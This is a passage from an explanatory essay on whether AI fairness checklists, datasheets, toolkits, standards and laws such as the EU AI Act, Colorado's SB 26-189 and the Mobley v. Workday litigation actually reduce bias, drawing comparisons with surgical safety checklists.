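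Deon is also awkward for the people most likely to customise it. Changing its questions requires some familiarity with typed commands or with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a product manager may not be familiar with either.

### What surgery and aviation suggest

People who promote fairness checklists often point to fields that have used checklists for longer. On the project page for its *AI Fairness Checklist*, Microsoft credits checklists in aviation, medicine and structural engineering with "well-documented success in saving lives". In the study behind the list, Madaio and colleagues are more cautious. They found little research on whether checklists work in structural engineering, which they consider the closest parallel because engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. In aviation, researchers concluded that the checklist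 was only the "outer shell" of the problem. They advised airlines to fit each list to their own procedures, decide who reads an item and who confirms it, and allow changes later.

The best data on checklists come from medicine. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

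The study had no control group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew they were part of it. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, training, and feedback on its own weak points. Some habits clearly changed, as the share of patients appropriately given preventive antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though hospitals across the province soon reported using the checklist in at least 98%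 of operations.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's figures are compatible with a drop of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving found in the 2009 study. The Ontario patients also started at lower risk, and about 60% of their operations did not require a hospital stay. At the four hospitals in rich countries in the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

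Another possible explanation is that Ontario's staff completed the forms without properly carrying out the checks. The province did not require team training before public reporting began. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory list in only 39% of operations. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a more recent study of a Belgian surgical team that followed its checklist less closely than its members reported.

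Later research mostly favours the surgical checklist, with reservations. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell by 8.4 percentage points, from 19.9% to 11.5%, in operations where staff completed all three parts. They fell by 7.5 points across all operations after the introduction, including those where staff skipped some or all of the checklist. The 7.5-point figure is fairer because staff may skip the checklist in the most difficult cases. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

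In Scotland, a national safety programme that included the checklist coincided with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, according to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The checklist's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three associated the checklist with fewer deaths and complications, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and González Mariño rated confidence in their results "critically low". The checklist probably helps when a hospital introduces it with training and attention, but requiring hospitals to report its use may achieve much less.

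A checklist can improve practice without improving outcomes, as happened in a trial of a different WHO checklist. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) compared 60 matched pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. One facility in each pair received eight months of coaching. Four months after the coaching ended, staff at the coached facilities completed 62% of the items, 1.4 times the rate at the others, according to Harvard's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care*. But perinatal deaths, which include stillbirths, were 47 per 1,000 live births in both groups.

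### Why fairness is harder to put on a list

Surgeons know that giving an antibiotic shortly before an incision helps to prevent infection, but lenders have no comparable knowledge about whether to equalise approval rates or error rates. A surgical team works in one room for a few hours, and everyone can see whether the nurse has counted the sponges. The bank's team may spread its six stages over a year, with different people at each, and rejected applicants attend none of the meetings. A surgical pause takes minutes, while postponing a launch can cost months of revenue.

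The analogy with surgical checklists works better for how colleagues communicate. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. A scheduled question about fairness similarly gives a junior engineer a reason to speak in a launch meeting. Some fairness checks, such as running the same comparison between groups on each new version of a model, are also nearly as repeatable as a sponge count.

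Fairness checklists are harder to evaluate than hospital checklists. Hospitals record deaths whether or not they use a checklist, but a bank that never compares approval rates by group has no record of the disparity a fairness checklist is supposed to reduce. Few companies launch enough products for a before-and-after comparison. If a company found serious disparities in 10 of the 20 models it launched before adopting a checklist and in 7 of the next 20, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. Researchers can get a larger sample by giving many developers the same task, some with guidance and some without.

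## Experiments on whether guidance changes developers' decisions

Few experiments have tested whether guidance changes developers' decisions. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of practitioners. The available tests also measure different outcomes. A developer may notice a problem and leave it alone, or intend to fix it but drop the fix to meet a deadline. A developer who does act may still produce a model with the same disparity. Evidence that guidance helps people notice bias is therefore only weak evidence that it helps them correct it.

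### Datasheets and noticing

An engineer who trains a model on someone else's data may not know where the data came from. A datasheet is meant to tell them. In it, the dataset's makers answer a fixed list of questions about why and how they collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it and what people should use it for. A model card is a similar document for a finished model.

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers 171 photographs as possible training data and an assignment from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd chose the photographs so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white, an imbalance that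 could make the system less accurate for women and for people who do not appear white. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the work.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. In a sample this small, chance alone would give the datasheet group a lead at least that large about 15% of the time. Boyd decided what counted as raising a problem, and could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem. The datasheet also stated outright that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, which made problems easier to notice than they might be at work.

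Asking people directly worked at least as well. Boyd interviewed the engineers after the exercise and finally asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet and 10 of the 11 with one had named at least one issue. The other engineer had not opened the datasheet. This is encouraging for checklists, which largely consist of such questions, although engineers can infer from the question that there is something to find. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

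The engineers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening the pictures of light-skinned people. One dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too, but the other looked for a way to automate it. All four engineers who considered replacing the photographs altogether had a datasheet, which is perhaps the best sign that the datasheet influenced a decision. Nobody trained a model, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these plans would have reduced a disparity.

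Boyd's participants received a completed datasheet, but in a company, employees have to write one. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet template. Their existing documentation was largely ad hoc, and they wanted a format they could adapt to their own work.

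### Toolkits and the urge to run every test

A fairness toolkit is a software library that calculates fairness measures and offers methods for reducing disparities. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners while they worked on a model for a hospital. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, two popular toolkits. The other ten first worked on a model to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a similar model of patients' use of medical services.

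Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think about fairness unprompted. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, compared fairness measures and considered how to reduce any unfairness. But six of the ten newcomers ran every measure in the toolkit without asking what each one meant. Four of the nine practitioners with some experience did the same, as did two of the 11 with the most. The researchers saw no sign that toolkits affected whether people considered broader questions of harm, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all.

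This was a qualitative study, and its comparisons are weaker than Boyd's. The researchers did not randomly choose who learned a toolkit. The newcomers always took the tutorial between the two tasks, so practice could explain part of the change. The interview, in which the researchers kept asking about harms, could also explain part of it. The newcomers gave that conversation more credit than the toolkit. The evidence suggests that a toolkit can get people started on fairness, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's model became fairer.

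### A code of ethics and stated intentions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, based largely on real dilemmas, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

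The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any situation, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

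With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had a good chance of detecting a change in any one answer only if the change was at least around 27 percentage points, for example from 50% to 77%. The comparison group also read a one-line appeal to strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that appeal. The situations covered topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, but not bias in AI.

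Participants reported what they would do, and they risked nothing by giving the ethical answer in a questionnaire. A code of ethics that doesn't change even these answers probably won't persuade a developer to delay a launch, and one that did might still not change what developers do at work.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal predicted students' decisions better than seeing the code of ethics did. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story would have written the cheating software. Those students may have been more interested in ethics to begin with, so McNamara and colleagues suggest only that news stories might be a way to influence developers. A researcher could test this for fairness by adding a description of a real bias incident to each item on a checklist and showing that version to a random half of the participants.

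### Better data compared with advice

The best experiment so far examined the models developers built. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from facts on a job application. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and 60 were freelancers. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. Students received grades for accuracy, and freelancers could win bonuses.

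The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions. In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data as a sample that fits stereotypes about who is good at mathematics and is biased against women.

| Training data | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Biased predictions (the comparison group) |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
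| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, but mainly from less scatter |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

A reminder can improve accuracy without removing bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose five engineers predict the score of a woman who scored 270. Without a reminder, they predict 220, 240, 260, 280 and 300. These predictions miss by 26 points on average, and their mean is 260. With a reminder, they predict 250, 255, 260, 265 and 270. These miss by 10 points on average, but their mean is still 260, which is 10 points too low. If the engineers underpredict women's scores in this way but not men's, a company that tracks only accuracy will think the reminder solved the problem.

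The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice. Those who followed it may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success does not prove that the paper would help the others if they followed it too. A company that sends guidance to all its engineers gets the average result, and the longer guidance did worse on average than a reminder. The registration had listed the possibility that programmers would misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

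Better data reduced bias more than advice did. The workshop paper reports the direction of the main effects but not their size, so it does not show how large the difference was. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, as those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues think this is because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data.

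The comparison also puts advice at a slight disadvantage, because engineers with skewed data could not replace it. At work, a reminder might prompt a team to look for better data, as the bank in the previous section did when it added rent payments. The experiment also provided representative data for free, whereas a company may have to pay for it or be unable to get it.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs, so hiring more of them might not have reduced bias. However, two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy.

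### Fairness instructions for AI coding assistants

Many developers now have an AI assistant write this kind of program, so a company can put its fairness guidance in the assistant's instructions. Assistants seem to need such guidance. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested nine language models on writing machine-learning code and found that they used sensitive attributes in 88.3% of cases on average, ranging from 71.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B. Both are small open models, far less capable than the best assistants of late 2026, which may behave differently.

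The study treats leaving out sensitive attributes as a basic requirement of fairness. But a model can disadvantage women even without data on sex, as the résumé screener described earlier did, and a model that includes sex may use it to correct a disparity.

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that resembles the reminder Cowgill and colleagues gave to engineers. The prompt defines protected attributes as characteristics, such as sex, that may lead to discriminatory decisions. The model then chooses from a list of attributes, including age, sex, job, housing and savings, to use in a function that assesses credit risk.

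An assistant could respond to the instruction by just removing sex from the list. To find out whether the instruction reduced a disparity, researchers would have to test the finished function on people already known to have repaid or defaulted, much as Cowgill and colleagues compared predictions with real test scores. There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigns developers an assistant with or without fairness instructions and then measures disparities in the products they release.

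### Why most evaluations test ease of use

Designers of fairness tools usually test whether others can use them. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. They distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the desired change). Only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness. They chose the tools for variety from a search in late 2022, so the proportion may differ across the field.

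In a typical evaluation, one person tried a tool on a public dataset, often about credit, income or reoffending. Participants were often students or employees of the evaluators' own company. In one study, participants had to imagine being their team's decision-maker and review a colleague's analysis. That removed the hardest part of the job, because an engineer who finds a disparity usually has to convince a manager who wants to launch.

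Usability can conflict with effectiveness. Designers of responsible-AI tools often want people to stop and question how they usually work, but also promise that the tools will fit existing routines and need little or no new code. A checklist that makes a team cancel a launch might get poor ratings for convenience, while people may come to trust a well-liked automated test too much.

Berman and colleagues say better tests are lacking because researchers have trouble getting access to companies, tools change during a study, and the field has not agreed on what to measure or what a control group should look like. They recommend that evaluators first write down a theory of change (the causal steps from using the tool to achieving its goal) and then test each step. For a fairness checklist, those steps could be the five links in the chain from adoption to a lasting correction.

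### What a trial of a checklist would need

If several banks and insurers tested a fairness checklist on teams that build models to screen applicants, the researchers should assign whole teams at random, because a checklist is meant to change meetings and launch decisions. If they assigned individuals, people with and without the checklist would be building the same product. The comparison teams could hold meetings of the same length without the checklist, because the extra time to talk might otherwise explain any improvement.

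The main outcome should be a disparity in the deployed product, such as the gap in approval rates between groups of applicants who would repay. Outside evaluators would measure it six months after launch without knowing which teams had used the checklist. Before randomly assigning teams, the researchers should specify which groups they will compare for each team and which measure of disparity they will use. The evaluators should count cancelled products separately. If the checklist only made teams cancel the models with the largest gaps, the average gap among the remaining products would shrink even though no team had fixed anything.

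If evaluators find a serious disparity in a comparison team's product, they could hardly justify hiding it from the team, but disclosing it would give the team some of the benefit of a checklist. The researchers could limit this problem by measuring every product on the same date and reporting all the results at once. They could also give every team the checklist eventually, in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist.

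The checklist may also spread to comparison teams. An engineer might move to one and bring a copy, or a legal adviser shared by both groups might start asking the checklist's questions everywhere. The two groups would then become more alike, and the checklist would look less effective than it is. Assigning whole departments instead of individual teams reduces this spillover, but teams in the same department tend to be similar, so each one adds less information.

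The number of teams needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. A common approximation for the number in each group is

n = 16 × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across teams, a measure of how much it varies, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Assume that the average gap without a checklist is 8 percentage points and the standard deviation is 6.

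| Invented scenario | Difference between groups | Teams in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist halves the gap | 4 points | 36 |
| The checklist cuts the gap by a quarter | 2 points | 144 |
| The same effect, with departments of six similar teams assigned together | 2 points | 216 |
| The same effect, but a quarter of checklist teams ignore it and a quarter of comparison teams adopt it | 1 point | 576 |

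The third row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between teams in the same department. In the last row, the checklist works just as well for the teams that use it, but mixing between the groups halves the observed difference and quadruples the number of teams needed. Researchers could use many fewer teams if they studied products already in use and measured their gaps beforehand. If the gaps before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the study in the second row would need about 74 teams instead of 144.

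Companies sometimes experiment on their own developers. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people did programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant finished 42.3% faster on average. A checklist trial would need far more people, because each team provides only one result. With eight people per team, the trial in the second row of the table would need about 2,300 employees. A cheaper first step would be to hire developers into small temporary teams, give every team the same skewed data, a manager and a deadline, and let a random half use the checklist. This could show whether a team under pressure corrects a disparity, but not whether the correction would last in a real product.

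## Standards and laws that require companies to manage bias

A product team can drop a fairness checklist when a deadline gets close, but its company is less free to allow this if customers buy only from certified suppliers or a regulator can fine it. Standards and laws therefore mainly affect whether companies adopt and use tools like checklists. Most require a company to look for bias and put someone in charge of dealing with it, but let the company decide how much bias is acceptable.

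### What the main standards ask for

The four instruments below are all process requirements.

| Instrument | What a company does about bias | Who checks | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, 2023) | Evaluates fairness and documents the results | Nobody, unless a customer asks | There is no pass |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (international, 2023) | Assesses its systems' effects on people and manages the risks | A certification firm that the company pays | The company has a working management system |
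| IEEE 7003-2024 (international) | Records its decisions about bias throughout a system's life | The company, or an assessor it hires | The company followed the process |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examines its data for bias and takes "appropriate" measures | Usually the company, then national authorities | The company has declared that it complies |

The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose the bank from the checklist example used it for its loan model. Under "govern", the bank would name the people responsible. Under "map", it would describe who applies for loans and how the model could harm them. Under "measure", it would record the 12-point gap in approval rates between long-term residents and recent immigrants among applicants who would repay.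 Under "manage", it would decide whether to fix the model, withdraw it or accept the gap. The framework sets no maximum gap, so a bank that accepts the gap can still say it followed the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs its AI work as a whole. Senior managers adopt an AI policy. The company assesses how its systems could affect individuals and groups, then chooses controls from a list in the standard and explains any it leaves out. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification firm, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and check whether people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year, and may cover only one product or department.

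These auditors would check whether the bank had set a criterion, tested the model against it and acted on the result, but they would not normally recalculate its approval rates. Under the bank's limit of five points, a 12-point gap would be a failure it had to address. If the bank had chosen a limit of 15 points, the same model would have passed. The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone would notice if staff skipped the test, but very weak evidence about the size of the gap.

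IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from a professional association of engineers, deals only with bias. Its central document is a "bias profile", a running record of whom a system affects, how well the data represents them, which risks the team accepted and how results change after launch. At a bank, for example, an engineer who wanted to drop rent records to save money could look up why an earlier team had added them.

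### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU AI Act turns similar steps into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to use sufficiently representative data. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality-management system, with written procedures for testing, handling data and monitoring the product after sale. Neither article limits how much a system's results may differ between groups.

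Providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance. The main exception is for some biometric systems, which need approval from an outside body. National authorities can inspect any high-risk system later. For a large company, fines for breaking these rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

No company had to meet these duties in December 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A private company's system that is already on the market by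 the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early.

Standards matter more in Europe than in the United States because they can carry legal weight there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company gets a "presumption of conformity" if it follows a standard that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume the company meets the duties the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not. In practice, the people who write a standard on bias will largely decide what "appropriate measures" means.

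In July 2026, the European standards bodies adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard that supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The AI Standards Hub catalogue lists a separate standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, as a draft. To speed up their work, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a text if the earlier consultation goes well. When they do, comments from the consultation wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies might therefore be able to rely on a weak test for bias until the revision, even if a civil-rights group objected to it during the consultation.

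The 2026 amendment also loosens the privacy rules that have kept product teams from comparing groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The amendment also lets companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI, do this, though only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Companies can use this permission before the main duties begin. No one is required to collect the data, and applicants may still refuse to give it.

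### Colorado's change from prevention to explanation

In 2024, Colorado passed a much stricter law than the one it now has. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) lists risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments among the other duties. Following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have helped a company defend itself, which gave American firms a legal reason to adopt them.

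That law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. A federal court blocked enforcement later that month (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

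Under the new law, developers must tell their customers a system's purpose, the categories of data it was trained on and its known limitations. A company that uses the system for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must notify people in advance. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained employee who can overturn the decision and who "does not default to the system output". The company has to offer this review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

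The law does not require companies to test for bias or limit disparities. Developers disclose only the limitations they know of, so a developer that never compares results by group has less to disclose. An immigrant rejected by the bank would learn why the model turned down their application, but not that it rejects creditworthy immigrants almost twice as often as creditworthy long-term residents.

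Individual reviews would probably narrow that gap only slightly. If a tenth of the rejected applicants who would have repaid ask for a review, and the reviewer reverses half of those decisions, the approval rate rises from 85% to 85.75% for residents and from 73% to 74.35% for immigrants. The gap falls from 12 points to 11.4. It would fall by less if immigrants were more reluctant than residents to ask for a review.

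Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would require the equivalent of 0.4 full-time employees.

The bill does more to clarify who pays when an AI system breaks existing discrimination law. Courts will divide fault between the developer and the company that used the system. A contract can no longer make either of them cover damages for the other's discriminatory acts, so a developer cannot use its bargaining power to pass its share on to customers.

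### Existing discrimination law in California and federally

California's employment rules also build on existing discrimination law. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated hiring and require employers to keep records for four years. They do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested, how well it tested, what it found and how it responded all count as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer that found a large disparity in its screening tool and kept using it would therefore gain little from having tested.

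Discrimination law has not prevented large racial disparities in AI hiring. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. The study does not show how large the disparities would have been without the threat of lawsuits.

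California's legislature passed further AI bills in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). One would require developers of clinical AI to take reasonable steps to find and reduce biased effects. Another would bar employers from firing or disciplining workers based solely on an AI system's output. Both were awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

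Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which ban unjustified adverse impact. The EEOC then began closing complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines, described earlier, continued this policy. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that a separate executive order challenges state AI laws. The disparate-impact ban remains law, but its enforcement now depends mostly on states and private plaintiffs.

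### Mobley v. Workday and the threat of liability

In an adverse-impact case, the court considers whether the tool disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification. The plaintiff does not have to show that the company skipped a procedure, so liability is closer to an outcome requirement. But nobody sets the limit in advance, and a company may learn what it was only after years in court.

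The leading case in AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its system had rejected him more than 100 times. Workday replied that the employers had made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated the task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent.

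In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at that stage as low. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, stress that under the ruling Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. In July 2026, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

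More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

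If suppliers can be held liable, the company best able to change the product has a financial reason to do so. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so one correction there could do more than thousands of employers each reviewing their own settings. But the strength of this incentive depends on how likely the supplier is to lose in court. If removing a disparity would cost a supplier $2 million and losing a case would cost it $50 million, the correction saves money on average only if the chance of losing is above 4%.

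Plaintiffs struggle to raise that chance because they lack data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge ruled this way because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice rather than business use. They advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing too.

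That advice could make companies less likely to correct the bias they detect. Engineers need the test results to fix a model, but the more widely a company uses them in product development, the harder it becomes to argue that the tests were only for legal advice. But some companies might not test at all if plaintiffs could obtain every result. California's rules give employers some reason to disclose their results, because an employer that wants credit for its testing will usually have to show the court what it found.

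### Symbolic compliance and the case for formal structures

Sociologists studied how organisations respond to such pressure long before AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep these structures separate from daily work so that they don't interfere with it. Edelman applied a similar idea to American employers in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do, so they created equal-opportunity offices and rules to show that they were trying to comply.

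Courts then helped turn these symbols into a defence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

The EU's presumption of conformity carries a similar risk, because an authority may look less closely at a company that follows a listed standard. The Commission's review is meant to exclude standards that fall short of the law, but it covers only a standard's text, not how each company applies it. Colorado's new law avoids part of the problem, because complying with it is no defence against a discrimination claim.

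Formal structures can also give insiders more power. Practitioners in the checklist studies wanted an official procedure so that they could raise concerns without annoying their colleagues. Edelman and Petterson found in *Symbols and Substance in Organizational Response to Civil Rights Law* (1999) that employers with equal-opportunity structures ran more recruitment programmes, and that these programmes diversified the workforce, though the structures by themselves did not.

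The best evidence for this view is Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), which followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. The share of women and Black people in management grew most broadly after employers made someone responsible for diversity, for example by appointing diversity staff or a committee. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had less effect, though they worked better where someone was responsible for diversity. Employers chose when to make these changes, so other reforms at the same time may explain part of the result.

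If the same holds for AI, the most useful part of a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 may be its requirement to assign responsibility, provided the person responsible has a budget and access to senior managers. The comparison is imperfect because a committee can see how many women an employer promotes, but someone has to calculate a gap in loan approvals before the committee can see it.

### Whether certified companies have fewer problems

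No published study appears to have measured disparities in companies' AI systems before and after certification. Consultancies publish surveys that link AI governance to good results. In a 2025 EY survey of 975 senior executives, companies with oversight committees and real-time monitoring were more likely to report improved revenue growth and cost savings. However, EY sells advice on AI governance, and executives who have paid for a governance programme have some reason to say it worked. Revenue growth is also a poor guide to whether a product treats groups equally.

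Even an accurate count of bias incidents could make a certificate look effective when it isn't, because careful companies are more likely to seek one. Suppose 100 careful companies each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and 100 careless ones each have a 30% chance. If 60 careful and 20 careless companies get a certificate that has no effect, the expected incident rate would still be 15% among certified companies, compared with about 23% among the rest.

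| Invented example | Companies | Expected incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Not certified | 120 | 28 | 23% |

Certified companies have about a third fewer incidents per company than uncertified ones, though certification did not prevent any incidents. Better record-keeping at certified companies could have the opposite effect on the figures by increasing the number of incidents they record.

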